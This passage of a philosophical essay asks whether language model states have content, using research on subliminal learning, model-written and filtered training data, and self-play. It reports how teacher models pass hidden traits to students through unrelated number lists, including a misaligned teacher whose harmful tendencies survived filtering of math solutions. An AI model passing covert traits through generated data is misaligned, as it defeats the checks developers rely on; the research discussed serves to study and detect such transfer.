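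Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small LoRA addition. It also depended on the wording of the system prompt. One student model trained with a prompt naming ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when given one naming Qwen. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a much smaller model, so Nief and colleagues may be right about the models they studied.

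*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of the mechanism. The owl prompt has roughly the same effect on the teacher's activations as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. Cancelling the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the student's new preference. Students also learn vectors chosen at random, but these give them no recognisable trait.

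### Did anything about owls get through?

None of these experiments was designed to test theories of content. Subliminal learning is not a counterexample to those theories, even though the student seems to learn about owls from data that have nothing to do with owls. The student shares its pre-training with the teacher, so it already had whatever states it has about owls. Training on the numbers made it activate those states more often. Like the constant shifts that Gröger and colleagues added to frozen models, this training changed when existing patterns appear.

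The lists carry information about the teacher, which would have written different numbers if it had a different favourite animal. But carrying this information does not make the numbers about owls, just as smoke is a sign of fire without being about fire.

Selection-based theories also explain why the student's new preference is not a new function. The vector persisted because it made the student better at predicting numbers. Printing "owl" never reduced an error during that training, so it is a side effect, like the noise a heart makes. The random vectors support this account, since students learn them just as they learn the meaningful ones. Distillation passes on whatever changed the teacher's outputs, whether or not it related to a subject.

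A student model may pick up a topic from its teacher without picking up the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared students whose teachers loved cats with students whose teachers hated them. Asked for an animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model, so these students should not be described as having learned their teachers' opinion of cats. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it.

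M2 could pass on traits in this way too. The theorem requires teacher and student to have equal weights, whatever made them equal. If someone gave M2 the owl prompt and trained a copy of M1 on its numbers, the copy would come to favour owls exactly as if M1 had been the teacher. So the transfer of a trait from one model to another does not show that the first model had any content to pass on.

A harder case comes from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a small digit-recognition network. The network had ten outputs for the digits and up to 50 extra outputs that stood for nothing. The researchers trained a teacher network on images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. A student network began with the teacher's starting weights and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with high accuracy, though its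 training had included no images of digits and no corrections to its digit outputs.

The student that had never trained on a 3 learned from probabilities that indicated how much each image resembled a 3. In the noise experiment, by contrast, the extra outputs indicated nothing about digits to anyone, and the training worked by pulling the student's weights towards the teacher's. This is more like roughly copying the weights than teaching. If copies inherit functions, the student's digit states can inherit theirs from the teacher, but if each system has to learn for itself, those states have no functions, no matter how well the student recognizes digits.

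### Text written by models

When developers train a model on text that another model wrote, the new model is in student A's position. The text depends on the world through the people whose writing trained the first model. If a third model learns from the second, and a fourth from the third, the connection to the world remains, but each step can lose information.

Suppose that one in every thousand sentences a model writes mentions that Peano taught in Turin, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, neither the new model nor any model trained only on its output can learn the fact. If each new model reproduces the frequencies in its own sample, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73% by the fifth generation. Common facts are much less likely to disappear, because a sample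 will nearly always include them.

This loss affects the two conditions on content differently than it affects reference. If nothing in the fifth model's training depended on where Peano taught, none of its states can have been selected for tracking that fact. But if the name still appears in other sentences, it can still refer to Peano, since a chain of uses can survive the loss of almost everything people knew about the person.

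Traits that models pass on subliminally can also fade. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models in which each learned from the one before. In chains where the first student acquired the trait, the trait weakened slowly over later generations but did not vanish.

### Text that somebody checked

Filtering can supply a connection to the world that the original text lacked. Suppose a fact-checker reads 1,000 sentences from M2 as English and removes the 130 that are false. A new student, C, trains on the remaining 870. If Australia's capital had been Melbourne, the checker would have removed the sentence that gives it as Canberra, and C would have learned something different. So C's weights depend on facts about Australia, even though M2's do not.

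The case that C represents anything is therefore stronger than the case for B, although both learned from a chance duplicate. The sentences that trained C were kept because they were true, and the checker's reading connects the names in them to the people and places that English speakers use them for. However, a filter can only remove sentences. If Melbourne had been the capital and M2 had never printed "Melbourne", C would not have learned the right answer, because the filter would only have removed the wrong one.

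Different checks connect text to different things. A program that verifies every step of a proof connects the text that passes to what follows from the axioms. A laboratory that makes a proposed compound and measures its melting point connects the text to the compound itself. A check on form alone connects the text to very little. In one experiment, van der Weijden and colleagues had teachers continue chess openings and kept the replies that used correct notation, without checking whether the moves were legal. In preliminary tests, the models had rarely produced a fully legal continuation. Training on these replies encouraged students to track how people write chess moves much more than where the pieces were.

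Even a good check on generated data guarantees only the properties it tests. Cloud and colleagues asked the teacher they had trained on insecure code to solve school mathematics problems step by step. They kept a solution only if the final answer was correct and another model found no sign of harmful intent, which removed 56% of this teacher's solutions. The student still gave harmful or antisocial answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time. Its states for arithmetic may persist because they lead to correct answers, but the check on those answers doesn't explain in the same way why the student's other habits persist.

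### Self-play and data from programs

A model can also generate its own problems and learn from a program that checks its answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that proposes small programming tasks and tries to solve them, while software runs the code to check the answers. For example, the model gets a reward if it predicts that a program will return 7 and the program does. The paper's tables list "No data" as the source of the training problems, whereas a comparable system used 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 coding problems that others had collected.

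The description applies only to this last stage of training. The model started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been pre-trained on text, and any states it has about cities probably came from that pre-training. Self-play adds a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program returns 7. If states persist because they help the model predict such results, there is good reason to think they are about what programs do. The same training could give M2 states about programs without giving it any about Canberra.

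Those states need not correspond to ideas that programmers have. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if language models have content, it may be partly or wholly "alien", because success in their training differs so much from success for people. Self-play makes this more likely, since no human text steers the model towards human categories during that stage.

Developers can also generate training data with an ordinary program instead of a model. The source may be a formal language, whose rules determine which strings of symbols are allowed, or a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Suppose a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is on now. Starting from 00100, the row becomes 01010 and then 10001. A model that learns to predict the next row can make mistakes, because the rule determines the correct answer. If the model also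 has a state that tracks the third cell, and later layers use that state, its relation to the cell is much like Othello-GPT's relation to a square on the board.

Data generated by a program can still depend on another model. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher model with a favourite animal began its lists with each number, then had a program draw numbers at random with those frequencies. In their small Pythia models, students trained on the program's lists acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own lists. In another family, OLMo, the figure was 5% to 36%. The program had no preference and no access to the teacher's weights, but its frequencies came from the teacher.

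With the cellular automaton, there is no such source to trace. The model's states can be about the cells, because the cells determined whether its predictions were right. A biologist might use the same rule to describe how pigment spreads along the edge of a growing shell, and the model would predict the shell's pattern as well as it predicts the row of cells. On a selection-based theory, that would not make its states about pigment, because no shell influenced its training. They could come to be about pigment if the biologist then trained the model on measurements from real shells. On Williams's theory, the biologist would only have to start using the model to predict shell patterns.
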